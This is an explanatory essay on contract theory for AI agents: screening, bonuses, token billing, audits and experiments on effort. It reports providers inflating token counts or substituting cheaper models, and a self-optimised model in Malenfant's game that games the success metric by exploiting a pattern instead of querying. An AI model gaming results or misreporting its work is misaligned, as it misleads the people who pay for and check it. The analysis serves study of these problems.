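# Screening and selecting AI agents for delegated tasks when effort cannot be observed

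## Hidden ability, hidden effort, and the two tools against them

A principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, who has its own interests and knows things the principal does not. Economists developed the theory around employers and workers. Computer scientists now also apply it to AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a large language model, that carry out multi-step tasks without supervision.

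A company asks a coding agent to fix a bug in its billing code and later receives a patch. The company is the principal. The agent is the AI system together with its operator, the firm that runs the system, pays for the computing and collects the payment. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, give bug-fixing as an example of this kind of delegation and treat the agent as a black box. The principal sees how good the result is, but not which model the agent ran or how many tokens it used. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and much of the cost of running a model depends on their number.

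The company cannot observe the agent's type or the operator's effort. Type covers whatever is already true of the agent when the company hires it, such as how well it can trace a fault through unfamiliar code and whether it aims for a correct repair or just a patch that looks correct. Effort is what the operator chooses to put into the job once hired. It can run a large or small model, and it can run the full set of checks on the patch or skip them. Whether the AI system itself can withhold effort is a separate question. The operator clearly can, and has a reason to, because it pays for the computing while the company gets the benefit of a better patch.

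Hidden type causes adverse selection, and hidden effort causes moral hazard. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, distinguish the two by timing, since an agent's type is private information before delegation and its actions are private afterwards. Their principal can be a supervising language model that assigns subtasks to other models. Such a supervisor is about as badly placed as the company. It has not seen a sub-agent's context window, cannot read the sub-agent's policy from its weights, and gets at best a selective account of its reasoning.

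A failed patch looks the same whether an able agent cut corners or a weak one did its best, but the company would want to respond differently in the two cases.

### Type and action, stated formally

*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) models hidden ability and hidden effort together in a labour market for AI agents. An agent of type *θ* decides whether to accept a contract and, if it does, chooses an action *a*. Both *θ* and *a* may have many dimensions. The action costs the agent *c*(*θ*, *a*), chiefly in computation, and produces a value *Z*(*θ*, *a*), which rises with type and action but also depends on chance. The client sees *Z* but not *θ* or *a*, so the payment, *p*(*Z*), can depend only on *Z*. The client earns *Z* − *p*(*Z*) and the agent earns *p*(*Z*) − *c*(*θ*, *a*). Each side's outside option, what it gets without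 a deal, is zero.

Effort is hidden partly because the result also depends on chance. Without chance, a client who knew the agent's type could often infer its effort from the result.

This model assumes that a higher type always means more value, which is reasonable if type means skill. The assumption fits AI agents less well if type also covers aims, because an agent with bad aims may do more damage the more able it is. *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (2025) avoids this problem by defining a type only by the cost of each action and the probability of each outcome under each action. The numerical example further on uses this definition.

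### Four tools that are easy to confuse

Before hiring, the company can screen candidates with a test, such as a batch of old bugs whose correct fixes it already has. This addresses hidden ability (type) but not hidden effort, because the operator can still use a different model or a smaller budget on the real job.

Economists also use the word "screening" for something else. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Algorithmic Contract Theory*, note it as another name for the whole family of adverse-selection models, in which the uninformed party moves first and sets the terms. A common device in that family is a menu of contracts. The company might offer a decent flat fee with a small bonus alongside a low fee with a large bonus, and let the candidates sort themselves, with the able ones (if the terms are right) taking the large bonus. Nobody sits a test. A menu also addresses type,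 but it acts at the moment of signing and it relies on agents knowing how good they are. That assumption may not carry over. Zhang and colleagues suppose that an AI agent does not perfectly know its own type and has to learn about it through costly experiments on itself. A test works whether or not the agent knows. (An operator that publishes its own benchmark scores is doing something different again. There the informed party moves first, and economists call it signalling.)

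Payment by result addresses hidden effort. The company fixes the terms before the work and pays after it, and the terms influence how much the operator decides to spend on the work. Most customers do not currently pay for AI this way. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes current pricing as mostly per token or by subscription. Per-token pricing rewards the wrong kind of spending because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it gives the agent a reason to produce needlessly long responses.

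Inspection means paying to look at the work itself, for example by having an engineer read the patch and the logs. It happens after the work and before the payment, and the company bears the cost each time. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), the principal sees an outcome and then decides whether to buy an inspection; after some outcomes it pays nothing and saves the expense of inspecting. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) covers a related case, in which the agent proposes one of several alternatives. The principal may pay to verify the proposal, or skip the agent and inspect the alternatives itself. Inspection can uncover hidden effort directly, but it changes the operator's behaviour only if the operator expects it and stands to lose by it.

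### The running example and its two bonuses

One small example will serve throughout. Its numbers are inventions, chosen for easy arithmetic, and no measurement of any real agent stands behind them.

A patch that works is worth 10 to the company, and one that fails is worth nothing. Effort costs the operator 1. Half of the candidates are strong and half are weak. Everyone's outside option is worth zero, and an agent indifferent between working and not working chooses to work. The last two rows of the table follow from the others, as the steps below it show.

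| | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if it works | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of success if it does not | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gain in that chance from working | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Smallest bonus that makes it work | 2 | 2.5 |
| Rent at that bonus | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The company pays a bonus *b* if the patch works and nothing if it fails. Dütting and colleagues prove that no other contract is better for the company when there are only two outcomes and failure is worth zero. The intuition is that paying for failure rewards the outcome that idleness makes more likely. This bonus is also a linear contract, which gives the agent a fixed share of the outcome's value. For example, a bonus of 2 on a patch worth 10 is a one-fifth share.

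Suppose the company knows that its agent is strong. If the agent works, it expects 0.9*b* − 1. If it does not, it expects 0.4*b*. It works when

0.9*b* − 1 ≥ 0.4*b*, that is, when *b* ≥ 1 / (0.9 − 0.4) = 2.

This is the incentive constraint: working must pay the agent at least as well as not working. For the weak agent the same step gives 1 / (0.6 − 0.2) = 2.5. In general, if effort costs *c* and raises the chance of success from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the smallest bonus that makes the agent work is

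*b* = *c* / (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

When the bonus is exactly 2, the strong agent is indifferent between working and not working, so the convention about ties applies. The convention is harmless because a bonus slightly above 2 would make the agent strictly prefer to work.

The bonus in the formula depends on how much effort raises the chance of success, not on the agent's level of ability, so even a very able agent can require a large bonus. An agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time without trying and 98 per cent when it tries would need a bonus of 1 / 0.03, or about 33, for a patch worth 10. The company would do better to accept the 95 per cent success rate and pay no bonus. Dütting and colleagues find the same thing in teams, where the member whose work matters least to success needs the highest pay relative to its cost, because it can otherwise rely on the others' work.

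All this assumes that the operator works out its best response to the contract and acts on it. That is a familiar idealisation of human workers, but it may be closer to the truth for AI agents. In the earlier of their two surveys, Dütting and colleagues think it reasonable to expect a "hyper-rationality" from programmed agents that one would hesitate to ascribe to people. In the later survey they are more cautious and list shifting assumptions about rationality among the new challenges.

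### Why the strong agent keeps 0.8

The second condition, the participation constraint, requires the agent to expect at least its outside option, or it will turn the job down. For the strong agent that means 0.9*b* − 1 ≥ 0, so a bonus of about 1.11 would be enough for it to accept. But getting it to put in the effort takes a bonus of 2, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. This surplus over its cost and its outside option is its rent.

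This rent comes from hidden effort alone, since the calculation assumed that the company knew the agent was strong. If the company offered a bonus of 1.11, the operator would accept, spend nothing, and collect the bonus in the 40 per cent of cases where the patch works anyway. That gives it an expected 0.44, while working would earn it nothing. To make work attractive, the company has to leave the operator as much as it could get by idling, which at a bonus of 2 is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. An agent that could never succeed without effort would earn no rent, because idling would earn it nothing.

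If the company could charge the operator an entry fee of 0.8, the operator would earn no rent and would still work. Dütting and colleagues describe the extreme version, known as selling the project to the agent. In the example, the operator would pay the company 8 up front and keep the full 10 from a working patch. The operator would still make the effort, since that raises its expected takings by 5 at a cost of 1, and it would just break even on average. With a bonus of 2, the company expects to keep 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 7.2. Selling the project would give it 8 for certain, and the extra 0.8 is the rent the operator no longer receives.

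Limited liability, the rule that payments run only from principal to agent, forbids such arrangements. The usual justification is that the principal has more money than the agent. That is reasonable when a firm hires a freelancer, but much less convincing when a small company hires an agent operated by a large AI firm. In that case, fines would be missing because the terms of service leave them out, and a customer with bargaining power might recover some of the rent.

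The rent also limits how much the company should spend on inspection. If the company could pay *k* to find out whether the operator had worked, it could pay the operator 1 for proven effort and nothing otherwise, and would keep 9 − 1 − *k*. This is more than 7.2 only if *k* is below 0.8. The limit rises to about 0.89 if the company inspects only successful patches and pays about 1.11 when both the patch and the effort pass, because the one patch in ten that fails needs no inspection.

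If the strong agent had an outside option worth more than 0.8, it would turn down a bonus of 2, and the participation constraint would determine the pay. If the company does not know which type of agent it faces, a bonus of 2 gets only the strong agent to work, while a bonus of 2.5 gets both to work but overpays the strong one. Which bonus is better depends on the mix of candidates.

### What a test does to beliefs

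A test changes the mix. Say that strong agents pass with probability 0.9 and weak agents with probability 0.1. Of a hundred candidates, fifty are strong and 45 of those pass; fifty are weak and 5 of those pass. So among the fifty who pass, 45 are strong, and the share of strong agents has gone from 0.5 to 0.9. Among those who fail it has dropped to 0.1. In general, with a share *s* of strong candidates and pass rates *q*ₛ for the strong and *q*ᵥ for the weak, the share among those who pass is

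*s* *q*ₛ / (*s* *q*ₛ + (1 − *s*) *q*ᵥ).

This calculation uses Bayes' rule. The share of strong agents among those that pass depends heavily on the pool, and also on how often weak agents pass. If only one candidate in ten were strong, the same test would raise the share to just 0.5. A test that 90 per cent of strong agents and 60 per cent of weak ones pass would raise the share in the original pool from 0.5 to 0.6, a gain that hardly justifies running the test.

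Zhang and colleagues define an agent's reputation by the same rule, as the updated belief about its type given its history, which may include past output, clients' reviews, certificates and benchmark scores. They add that benchmark scores are often only weakly linked to performance on real jobs. So the pass rates in the formula have to be those of agents that are strong or weak at the company's own task. An agent that is strong at published exercises but weak at billing code counts as weak, and if many like it pass, *q*ᵥ is well above 0.1.

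Results on the job are also evidence of an agent's type, and the strength of that evidence depends on the bonus. At a bonus of 2.5, both types work, and a single success by an untested agent raises the probability that it is strong from 0.5 to 0.6. At a bonus of 2, the weak agent idles and succeeds only one time in five, so the same success raises the probability to about 0.82.

The test on its own does little for the company. With no test and no bonus, nobody works and the patch succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Hiring only agents that pass the test raises that to 38 per cent. A bonus of 2.5 without the test raises it to 75 per cent, and the two together raise it to 87 per cent. The test adds 8 points when agents are idle and 12 when they work, because effort widens the gap between strong and weak agents' success rates from 20 points to 30. These numbers are invented, and others would reverse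 the result. If effort raised the weak agent's success rate to 80 per cent instead of 60, the gap would shrink to 10 points once everyone worked, and the test would add less with the bonus than without it.

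## What effort means for an AI agent and who decides how much is spent

Payment by result assumes that someone can put more or less effort into the work and would rather put in less. That is a reasonable assumption about a human contractor, but with an AI agent it covers two parties. The operator picks the model and the budget, and the model itself may make choices during the task, such as how long to reason or whether to rerun the tests before reporting that a bug is fixed.

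Economic models usually treat an AI agent and its provider as a single agent. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) assume an agent that maximises its payment minus its cost, and they admit that this rests partly on "conflating AI agents with their providers". They argue that providers are profit-seeking firms and that the agents they build will probably make the same trade-off, by design or through training. The profit motive of firms is hard to dispute, but whether agents make the same trade-off is an empirical question. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen acknowledge that an AI agent's response to incentives is less clear than a person's and depends on its training.

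One of their cases combines the two kinds of effort. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, became worse at complex engineering tasks, and its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed this to two design changes. One let the model decide how long to think about a task, and the other added an effort setting with a middle level as the default. The changes saved tokens and reduced delay. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret them as an attempt to increase profit at users' expense. Whatever the motive, the model chose its thinking time only because Anthropic let it, and Anthropic also picked the default effort level.

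### What payment per token rewards

The operator's position is the easier one to analyse. Suppose that each token a provider reports brings in a fixed price *r*₀ and each token it generates costs about *c*₀ in energy, as Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, do. A provider that generates *n* tokens and reports *m* earns

*r*₀*m* − *c*₀*n*.

An honest provider reports *m* = *n* and earns (*r*₀ − *c*₀)*n*. Profit rises with every token billed and does not depend on the quality of the answer. The customer cannot easily check *m*, because the same text can split into tokens in several ways. For example, a model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens and the provider could report four, which doubles the charge.

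They prove that, among schemes that price each token separately and add up the prices, the only ones that remove the incentive to misreport are those that price a text as the sum of its characters' prices. If two ways of splitting a text into tokens had different prices, the provider would report the more expensive one, so every split must cost the same, including the split into single characters. If all characters have the same price, the customer pays by the character. This removes the incentive to miscount tokens, but the provider can still earn more from a long answer than from a short one, and it earns nothing extra for a correct one.

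According to *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a provider can profit by billing for more tokens or calls than it used, and also by running a cheaper model or tool than the one on the price list. Its extra profit is the difference between the bill, which is based on the reported quantity and the advertised quality, and the cost of what it ran.

In the running example, the operator's profit from selling tokens does not depend on whether the patch works. Suppose, for illustration, that it sells tokens at 20% above cost. Effort that costs it 1 then brings in 1.2, a profit of 0.2, and so does the same quantity of padding. If the operator can run a model that costs a quarter as much and still charge for the advertised one, its profit rises to 0.95.

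Payment per token at least covers the cost of working. Under a subscription the fee is fixed, so every extra token or check reduces the operator's profit, and the operator earns most by spending as little as its customers will tolerate. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen make the same point about subscriptions. They also describe a customer who asks a service to summarise medical records. The service routes the request to one of several models, and because the customer cannot see which, the service has an incentive to use the cheap one. Contracts that pay for quality are one way to counter this incentive.

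Hidden substitution also makes type harder to separate from effort. Type is supposed to be fixed before hiring, but an operator that can swap models after the screening test can replace a strong agent with a weak one. In the running example, an operator whose strong agent works for a bonus of 2 expects a payoff of 0.8. If it substitutes the weak agent, it will not make that agent work at that bonus, and it expects 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 plus whatever the cheaper model saves. The swap is worthwhile if the saving is above 0.4, and the company then gets an agent that succeeds one time in five instead of the one it tested, which succeeds nine times in ten.

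### What an outside audit can establish

Audits are meant to measure what the operator did. The most exact audit is also the narrowest, checking only whether the provider correctly counted the tokens in the visible text. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025), a trusted auditor knows the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. The auditor sends a query, estimates how many tokens the model would on average have used to write exactly the text that came back, and subtracts this estimate from the reported count. For an honest provider, the differences average zero.

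The auditor keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each query it multiplies the score by 1 + *λE*, where *E* is the difference and *λ* sets the weight given to the evidence. It flags the provider once the score passes 20. An honest provider's score is not expected to rise, so the chance that it ever passes 20 is at most about one in twenty. In experiments with Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, the audit caught the misreporting providers within about 70 outputs and kept false flags below 5 per cent.

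The auditor can compute the probabilities for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, but needs the provider's consent or a legal right of access for a proprietary one. The method also does not cover hidden reasoning, which can make up most of the bill. For the OpenAI reasoning models of early 2025, Sun and colleagues counted between 25 and 46 hidden reasoning tokens for every token of the answer. They also tested whether an outsider could estimate the length of the reasoning. On data from the model DeepSeek-R1, simple neural networks came within 25 per cent of the true length in only 20 to 29 per cent of cases. Better predictors may exist, but the number of reasoning tokens varies between runs of the same prompt, so an outsider cannot recover it exactly.

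A provider can report an honest count for an answer it made needlessly long. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit for this case. The audit detected 85.1 per cent of inflated services on average across four open-weight models, with false alarms below 2 per cent. It also flagged 7 of 15 real services as behaving consistently with inflation, whereas 15 honest services would produce only about 0.3 false alarms at a 2 per cent rate. That comparison holds only if the error rate measured on four known models also applies to services whose models and internal instructions outsiders cannot see. A flag also does not prove that a particular service inflated its answers.

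The evidence on model substitution is thinner. Chen and colleagues cite a study that found false claims about the models offered by unofficial access services. The study covered 17 such services, which appeared in 187 academic papers. They also cite audits of commercial gateways, which are firms that pass requests on to other firms' models. Those audits found undisclosed substitution and billing deviations of up to 62.8 per cent. Because these findings concern intermediaries, they show that substitution happens but not how often developers do it when selling their own models directly.

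Even a perfect audit of this sort would measure only what went into the work. It could confirm that the token count was correct and that the advertised model was used, even if nobody had tested the resulting billing patch.

### Whether the model itself responds to a cost

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a text game to test whether a model avoids effort. In the two-agent version of the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, each agent has a case with several options, one of which is unsafe. An agent cannot see which of its own options is unsafe, but the other agent can find out. At the work stage, an agent can either answer an easy question of its own and collect 0.35 points, or give up points to learn which of the other agent's options is unsafe. An agent that learns this can then post an anonymous warning. Then both agents choose, and the team succeeds only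 if each picks its best safe option. Effort here means giving up points to find a fact that helps someone else, which is the standard problem of working in a team.

Malenfant ran the game with fourteen open-weight and four frontier models. The cleanest test isolates a single decision. A scripted partner guarantees that the team succeeds if the tested agent queries and fails if it does not. Team success is worth 1 point in total and the tested agent receives a share *α* of it. With a query cost *k*, querying earns the agent *α* − *k* and its own question earns 0.35, so querying pays when

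*α* > 0.35 + *k*.

At a query cost of 0.10, for example, the agent needs a share above 0.45 to benefit from querying. Below that boundary, querying still helps the team but leaves the agent worse off. Five models each made 3,015 decisions across nine query costs, and three of them switched close to the predicted boundary. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and actual switching points, and how often each model queried when the payoff from querying was 0.05 below, equal to, or 0.05 above the alternative.

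| Model | Average error in the boundary | Queries just below | Queries at the boundary | Queries just above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.013 | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 0.024 | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |

The other two, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Anthropic's Fable 5, queried more than half the time at every setting. Muse queried 23 percentage points more often when its share was high, while Fable's rate hardly changed. Fable queried in 97.9 per cent of the decisions in which its own payoff favoured the other choice. Opus did so in 46.3 per cent of such decisions, so its switch near the boundary describes only part of its behaviour. Both models identified the better-paying action every time Malenfant checked, so bad arithmetic does not explain these choices. In their visible reasoning, they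 sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave the other agent's safety as the reason for accepting it.

The models did not show the steady tendency that a theory of effort would predict. In the full game, with no scripted partner, Fable queried in 55.6 per cent of episodes when querying was free, in 5.6 per cent at a cost of 0.15 and never at 0.40. Fable had ignored its own payoff in the isolated test, but in this one it was the first to stop querying. Sol's rate dropped from 98.9 per cent at a cost of 0.15 to 4.4 per cent at 0.40. Muse's fell from 76.7 per cent at no cost to 3.3 per cent at 0.40, but over the same range its replies mostly stopped following the required format, so part of that fall may not reflect a choice.

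Another finding in the paper bears more directly on payment by result. Malenfant used an automatic method called GEPA to let Muse rewrite its own instructions to raise its score. Team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent while querying fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent, so optimising for the result had removed almost all the effort, with no sign of this in the results. In the standard version of the game, the unsafe option always has the highest visible value, and the new instructions relied on that pattern instead of querying. When Malenfant changed the pattern, success fell to 12.5 per cent in one version and to zero in another.

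It is debatable how much this says about effort in real work. The payoffs are points in a text, and a query takes no more computation when the prompt states a higher cost for it. The prompt also gives the model its private payoff, so a model that follows the boundary may simply be doing as instructed. The game does show that a stated cost can change what some models do, and that the effect differs sharply between models and between settings.

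### Sixty tasks and a message about a bonus

If stated payoffs can matter, a principal might hope to get more work out of an agent by promising it a bonus in the prompt. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, a single-author preprint, Su (2026) compared that approach with spending more on the task. The 60 tasks fell into four families of 15: finding meeting times, summarising tables, answering questions that needed several documents, and planning jobs that depend on one another. Each task had an automatic check for correctness and ran under four conditions, for a total of 240 runs.

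Half the runs used a neutral prompt, and the other half added a message about competition and reward that included the line "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success". Separately, half the runs gave every task to a small DeepSeek model with 1,200 tokens for thinking and one attempt. In the rest, the more valuable tasks went to a larger Kimi model with 3,000 tokens, and every task got an outside check and one retry with feedback after a failure.

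The persuasive message had no detectable effect. With the small model, success was 90 per cent under the neutral prompt and 86.7 per cent under the persuasive one (p = 0.62), a difference of two tasks in sixty. Runs with the message used slightly more tokens, 879 per task against 823. With the larger allocation, every task succeeded under both prompts. The whole gain came from the meeting-time tasks, where success under the neutral prompt rose from 60 to 100 per cent. Tasks in the other three families were already all succeeding with the small model.

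That leaves fifteen tasks supporting the finding, each run once in each condition. Su's abstract gives p = 0.008 for the rise from 0.60 to 1.00, but the body of the paper gives that value for the rise in overall success under the persuasive prompt, and 0.032 for the rise under the neutral one. The allocation also combined a stronger model, more tokens, a check and a retry, so we can't tell from these runs which of them caused the improvement.

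The larger allocation cost 4.8 times as much, assuming a token from the larger model costs four times as much as one from the smaller. Token use rose by only 34 per cent. Su calculates that at this price the extra spending raises success per unit of cost only if the cheap setup succeeds less than 21 per cent of the time (1 divided by 4.8), and it succeeded far more often than that. But a principal usually cares about value minus cost. If a patch is worth 10, raising its chance of success from 0.6 to 1 adds 4 in expected value. If the ordinary run costs 1, the better one costs 3.8 more, so it is just worth buying even though expected value per unit of cost falls from 6 to about 2.

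Su reads the null result on wording as a sign that text is no incentive unless it changes what the agent can do or what it receives. That fits the game, where the stated payoffs made one action better than another and the persuasive message here did not. It is a weaker result than it may look, though. Nobody paid the models, as Su acknowledges, so the experiment cannot show how a model would respond to a real reward. The extra resources were no reward either: the models received them because the task was valuable, whatever they had done before. In the vocabulary of hidden effort, the principal simply chose a higher level of effort and paid for it. (The preprint also reports a simulation with large gains from a full system of incentives, but there the agent responds to incentives because the simulator's equations make it do so.)

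### The objection that an AI agent has no effort to withhold

If wording does not affect the model and the principal can set the resources directly, perhaps there is no hidden effort. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) builds its model on this assumption. A client hires a wealth manager, who hands work to an AI system. The system has no utility of its own, does not decide whether to take the job, and makes no "strategic choice of effort". It executes the specification it receives, and any departure is an execution error that testing can find. The manager steers the system by writing a better specification, not by setting a payment schedule.

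An older forum post co-written by Tom Davidson, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, agrees that AI systems will probably work by default, without a wage. But it suggests that principal-agent models would still apply, because computing power could replace the wage. That would require a system with goals of its own to use the extra computing power for. None of the experiments here tests for such goals, and the agents that companies now hire may not have them.

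For the model, the objection is a reasonable working assumption in many cases. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, with a token budget it has set and checks it has written, faces no hidden effort. It may face hidden ability, and the model may misread the task or stop too early, but these faults call for testing, and a bonus would not fix them. The assumption is less safe when the model decides how long to think or whether to look something up, because the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game shows that some models adjust such choices to a stated cost. A supporter of the objection could answer that these models were only executing a specification that happened to contain payoffs. That may well be right, but the principal still has an agent that skips useful work when its instructions make the work look costly.

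The objection fails for the operator, and Kurz and colleagues do not claim otherwise. In their model, the manager bears the costs of computing and supervision, and the usual incentive problem remains between the manager and the client. An obedient system serves the interests of whoever wrote its specification and pays for its computing. In their simulation, which used constructed clients, an AI that faithfully applied the weights declared in its specification chose a higher tier of service than the client's best option in six of eight decisions. Clients lost between 1,178 and 2,264 euros in value, and managers gained between 3,062 and 10,381 euros.

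### Who bears the cost, and does pay move them?

Payment can solve the problem of hidden effort only if someone other than the principal bears the cost of more work, and a larger payment would change what that party does.

If the company runs the agent itself, it bears the cost and should decide how much to spend, without offering anyone a bonus. If it buys a repair from an operator at a flat price, the operator bears the cost and has a reason to skimp, which a bonus for a working patch can counter. If the company pays per token, it bears the cost of honest work, so the danger is that the operator pads the work or secretly downgrades the model. When a supervising model hands subtasks to other models inside one firm, the firm pays for all of them. Offering those models points in a prompt may still change what they do, but five models gave such different answers in Malenfant's game that the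 firm would have to test its own before relying on this.

An operator that cares about money may still not respond to what one customer offers. Claude Code's default effort level applied to users in general, so one customer's bonus for one good patch would hardly have changed it. The bonus works only if the operator can spend more on that customer's job than on others and the customer is important enough to get such terms.

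## Paying for results when effort is hidden

Suppose the company already knows how able its agent is, and only the operator's spending on the job is hidden. The running example treats that spending as a yes-or-no choice. In practice, an operator can set a token budget of any size and choose which AI model to run. Sreenivas and Larson model both choices together, with the operator receiving a fixed share of the result's value.

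Economic models of paying for results when effort is hidden suit AI agents better than human workers in one respect, because anyone can run an open-weight AI model at a range of token budgets and measure its accuracy at each. A contractor's output can't be measured this way at every level of care.

### How many tokens a share buys

Quality rises with the number of tokens *x*, quickly at first and then ever more slowly towards a ceiling *M*:

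*q*(*x*) = *M*(1 − exp(−*kx*)).

The number *k* sets how fast the curve flattens. Each token costs the operator *c*, measured in the same units as quality, so a more valuable task has a lower *c*. If the operator's share is *a*, it earns

*aM*(1 − exp(−*kx*)) − *cx*.

It keeps adding tokens for as long as the next one brings in more than it costs. The next token brings in *aMk* exp(−*kx*). Setting this equal to *c* and solving for *x* gives

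*x* = ln(*a*/*t*) / *k*, where *t* = *c* / (*Mk*).

The threshold *t* is the share at which even the first token only just pays for itself. Below it, the operator spends nothing.

With this token budget, exp(−*kx*) equals *t*/*a*, so quality is *M*(1 − *t*/*a*). The company keeps the rest of the value:

*M*(1 − *a*)(1 − *t*/*a*) = *M*(1 + *t* − *a* − *t*/*a*).

A larger share gives away more of the value but also leads to more effort. The two effects balance where *t*/*a*² = 1, so the company's best share is *a* = √*t*.

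Take *t* = 0.04 and a ceiling of 100. The best share is then 0.2, and the table compares it with other shares.

| Operator's share | Quality | Computing cost | Operator's profit | Company's payoff | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 19 | 19.1 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 54 | 56.3 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 64 | 73.6 |
| 0.4 | 90 | 9.2 | 26.8 | 54 | 80.8 |
| 1 | 96 | 12.9 | 83.1 | 0 | 83.1 |

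At the best share, quality reaches 80 per cent of the ceiling. A single party that did the work and kept the whole value would reach 96 per cent and produce a surplus of 83.1. The contract produces a surplus of 73.6, about 11.5 per cent less. Raising the share from 0.2 to 0.4 would add 10 to quality but 20 to the operator's pay.

For every *t* below 1, the operator uses exactly half the efficient number of tokens, because ln(√*t*/*t*) is half of ln(1/*t*). Hidden effort causes greater losses on tasks where computing is more expensive relative to the value of the work. If tokens were four times cheaper (*t* = 0.01), the best share would be 0.1 and the loss 7 per cent. At *t* = 0.25, the best share is 0.5 and the loss is 19 per cent.

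A fixed payment on top of the share does not change how many tokens the operator chooses to use, so under limited liability the company sets it to zero. If the company checks every result, a fixed cost of checking doesn't change the best share either. It affects only whether the job is worth handing out. In the example, the company's payoff at the best share, before the cost of checking, is *M*(1 − √*t*)² = 64, so the company should hand out the job if checking costs less than 64.

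### When the operator switches to a stronger model

Now let the operator choose between a cheap model and a strong one. The strong model has the higher ceiling and the higher price per token. With its best token budget, a model with ceiling *M* and threshold *t* earns the operator

*M*(*a* − *t* − *t* ln(*a*/*t*)),

and the operator picks whichever model earns it more. If the strong model has the lower threshold in spite of its price, the operator always uses it. In the usual case its threshold is higher, and the operator uses the cheap model at low shares and changes over at one particular share. There the operator is indifferent between the two, but quality jumps. Sreenivas and Larson show that a switching share exists below 1 only if the strong model is the more efficient choice, meaning that it would produce the larger surplus if one party bore all the costs and kept all the value.

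In an invented example, the cheap model has a ceiling of 60 and a threshold of 0.04, and the strong model has a ceiling of 90 and a threshold of 0.09. If the company could dictate the model, it would choose the strong one and pay a share of 0.3, the square root of its threshold. But at that share the operator prefers the cheap model and switches only when the share reaches about 0.416. The company keeps 41.2 if it pays 0.416 and 38.4 if it accepts the cheap model at a share of 0.2, so it does better to pay for the switch.

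If the strong model's ceiling were 80, the company would settle for the cheap model instead. The operator would switch to the strong model only for a share of about 0.60, which would leave the company 27.4. The strong model would still produce the larger surplus, 55.5 against 49.9.

Mistakes about the share also reduce the company's payoff more here. With a single model, offering half or twice the best share lowers the payoff only from 64 to 54. With two models, offering a share of 0.41 instead of 0.416 gets the company the cheap model for nearly the full price of the strong one, and its payoff drops from 41.2 to about 32. Since nobody knows the switching share that precisely, a careful company would offer a little more than its estimate.

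### A learning program in the operator's place

Sreenivas and Larson fitted the quality curve to six open-weight models, two from each of the Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Gemma 4 families. The models answered 2,962 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and 12,032 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. For each token budget, they counted the correct answers finished within it. The curve fitted closely once they allowed for an initial stretch in which a model uses tokens without finishing any answers. On MATH this stretch was 134 tokens for the smallest Llama and about 1,000 for the DeepSeek models, which reason at length before they answer. The operator pays for these tokens regardless, so it needs a share somewhat above *t* to break even.

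The researchers then used a learning program as the operator. In each of 2,000 rounds, the program received a random share, chose one of two models and one of 21 token budgets, and earned that share of the accuracy on 16 questions minus the cost of the tokens. The table compares the share at which the program learned to switch with the share that the fitted curves predict.

| Models | Task | Predicted switch | Learned switch |
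|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and 3B | MATH | 0.367 | 0.409 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B and 7B | MATH | 0.731 | 0.817 |
| Gemma E2B and E4B | MATH | 0.255 | 0.286 |
| Llama 1B and 3B | MMLU-Pro | 0.589 | 0.633 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B and 7B | MMLU-Pro | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Gemma E2B and E4B | MMLU-Pro | 0.339 | 0.286 |

Four pairings of models from different families gave similar errors. In another four, the theory predicted that one model would always be better for the operator, and the program learned to always use that model. A second program, playing the company, tried 21 shares against the trained operator and settled near the one the theory predicted was best.

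These results support the shape of the curve and show that trial and error can find the best response. They are not evidence about how real operators behave, because the learning program was designed to maximise profit. The token prices were also assumed, and in most pairings the researchers set the strong model's price so that a switch would occur. Even the errors of about 10 per cent would matter in practice. A company that trusted the prediction for the Llama pair and offered 0.367 would have got the 1B model, because the program switched to the stronger model only at 0.409.

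When a language model made the operator's decisions instead, it did worse. Sreenivas and Larson gave three larger models the prices, the profit objective and a record of the last 20 rounds. All three chose the stronger Llama more often as the share rose, but more gradually than the theory predicts, and two chose it too often at low shares. All three bought too few tokens. The assumption that an AI agent finds its exact best response therefore looks safer when the operator uses a tuned routing program than when a language model makes the decisions.

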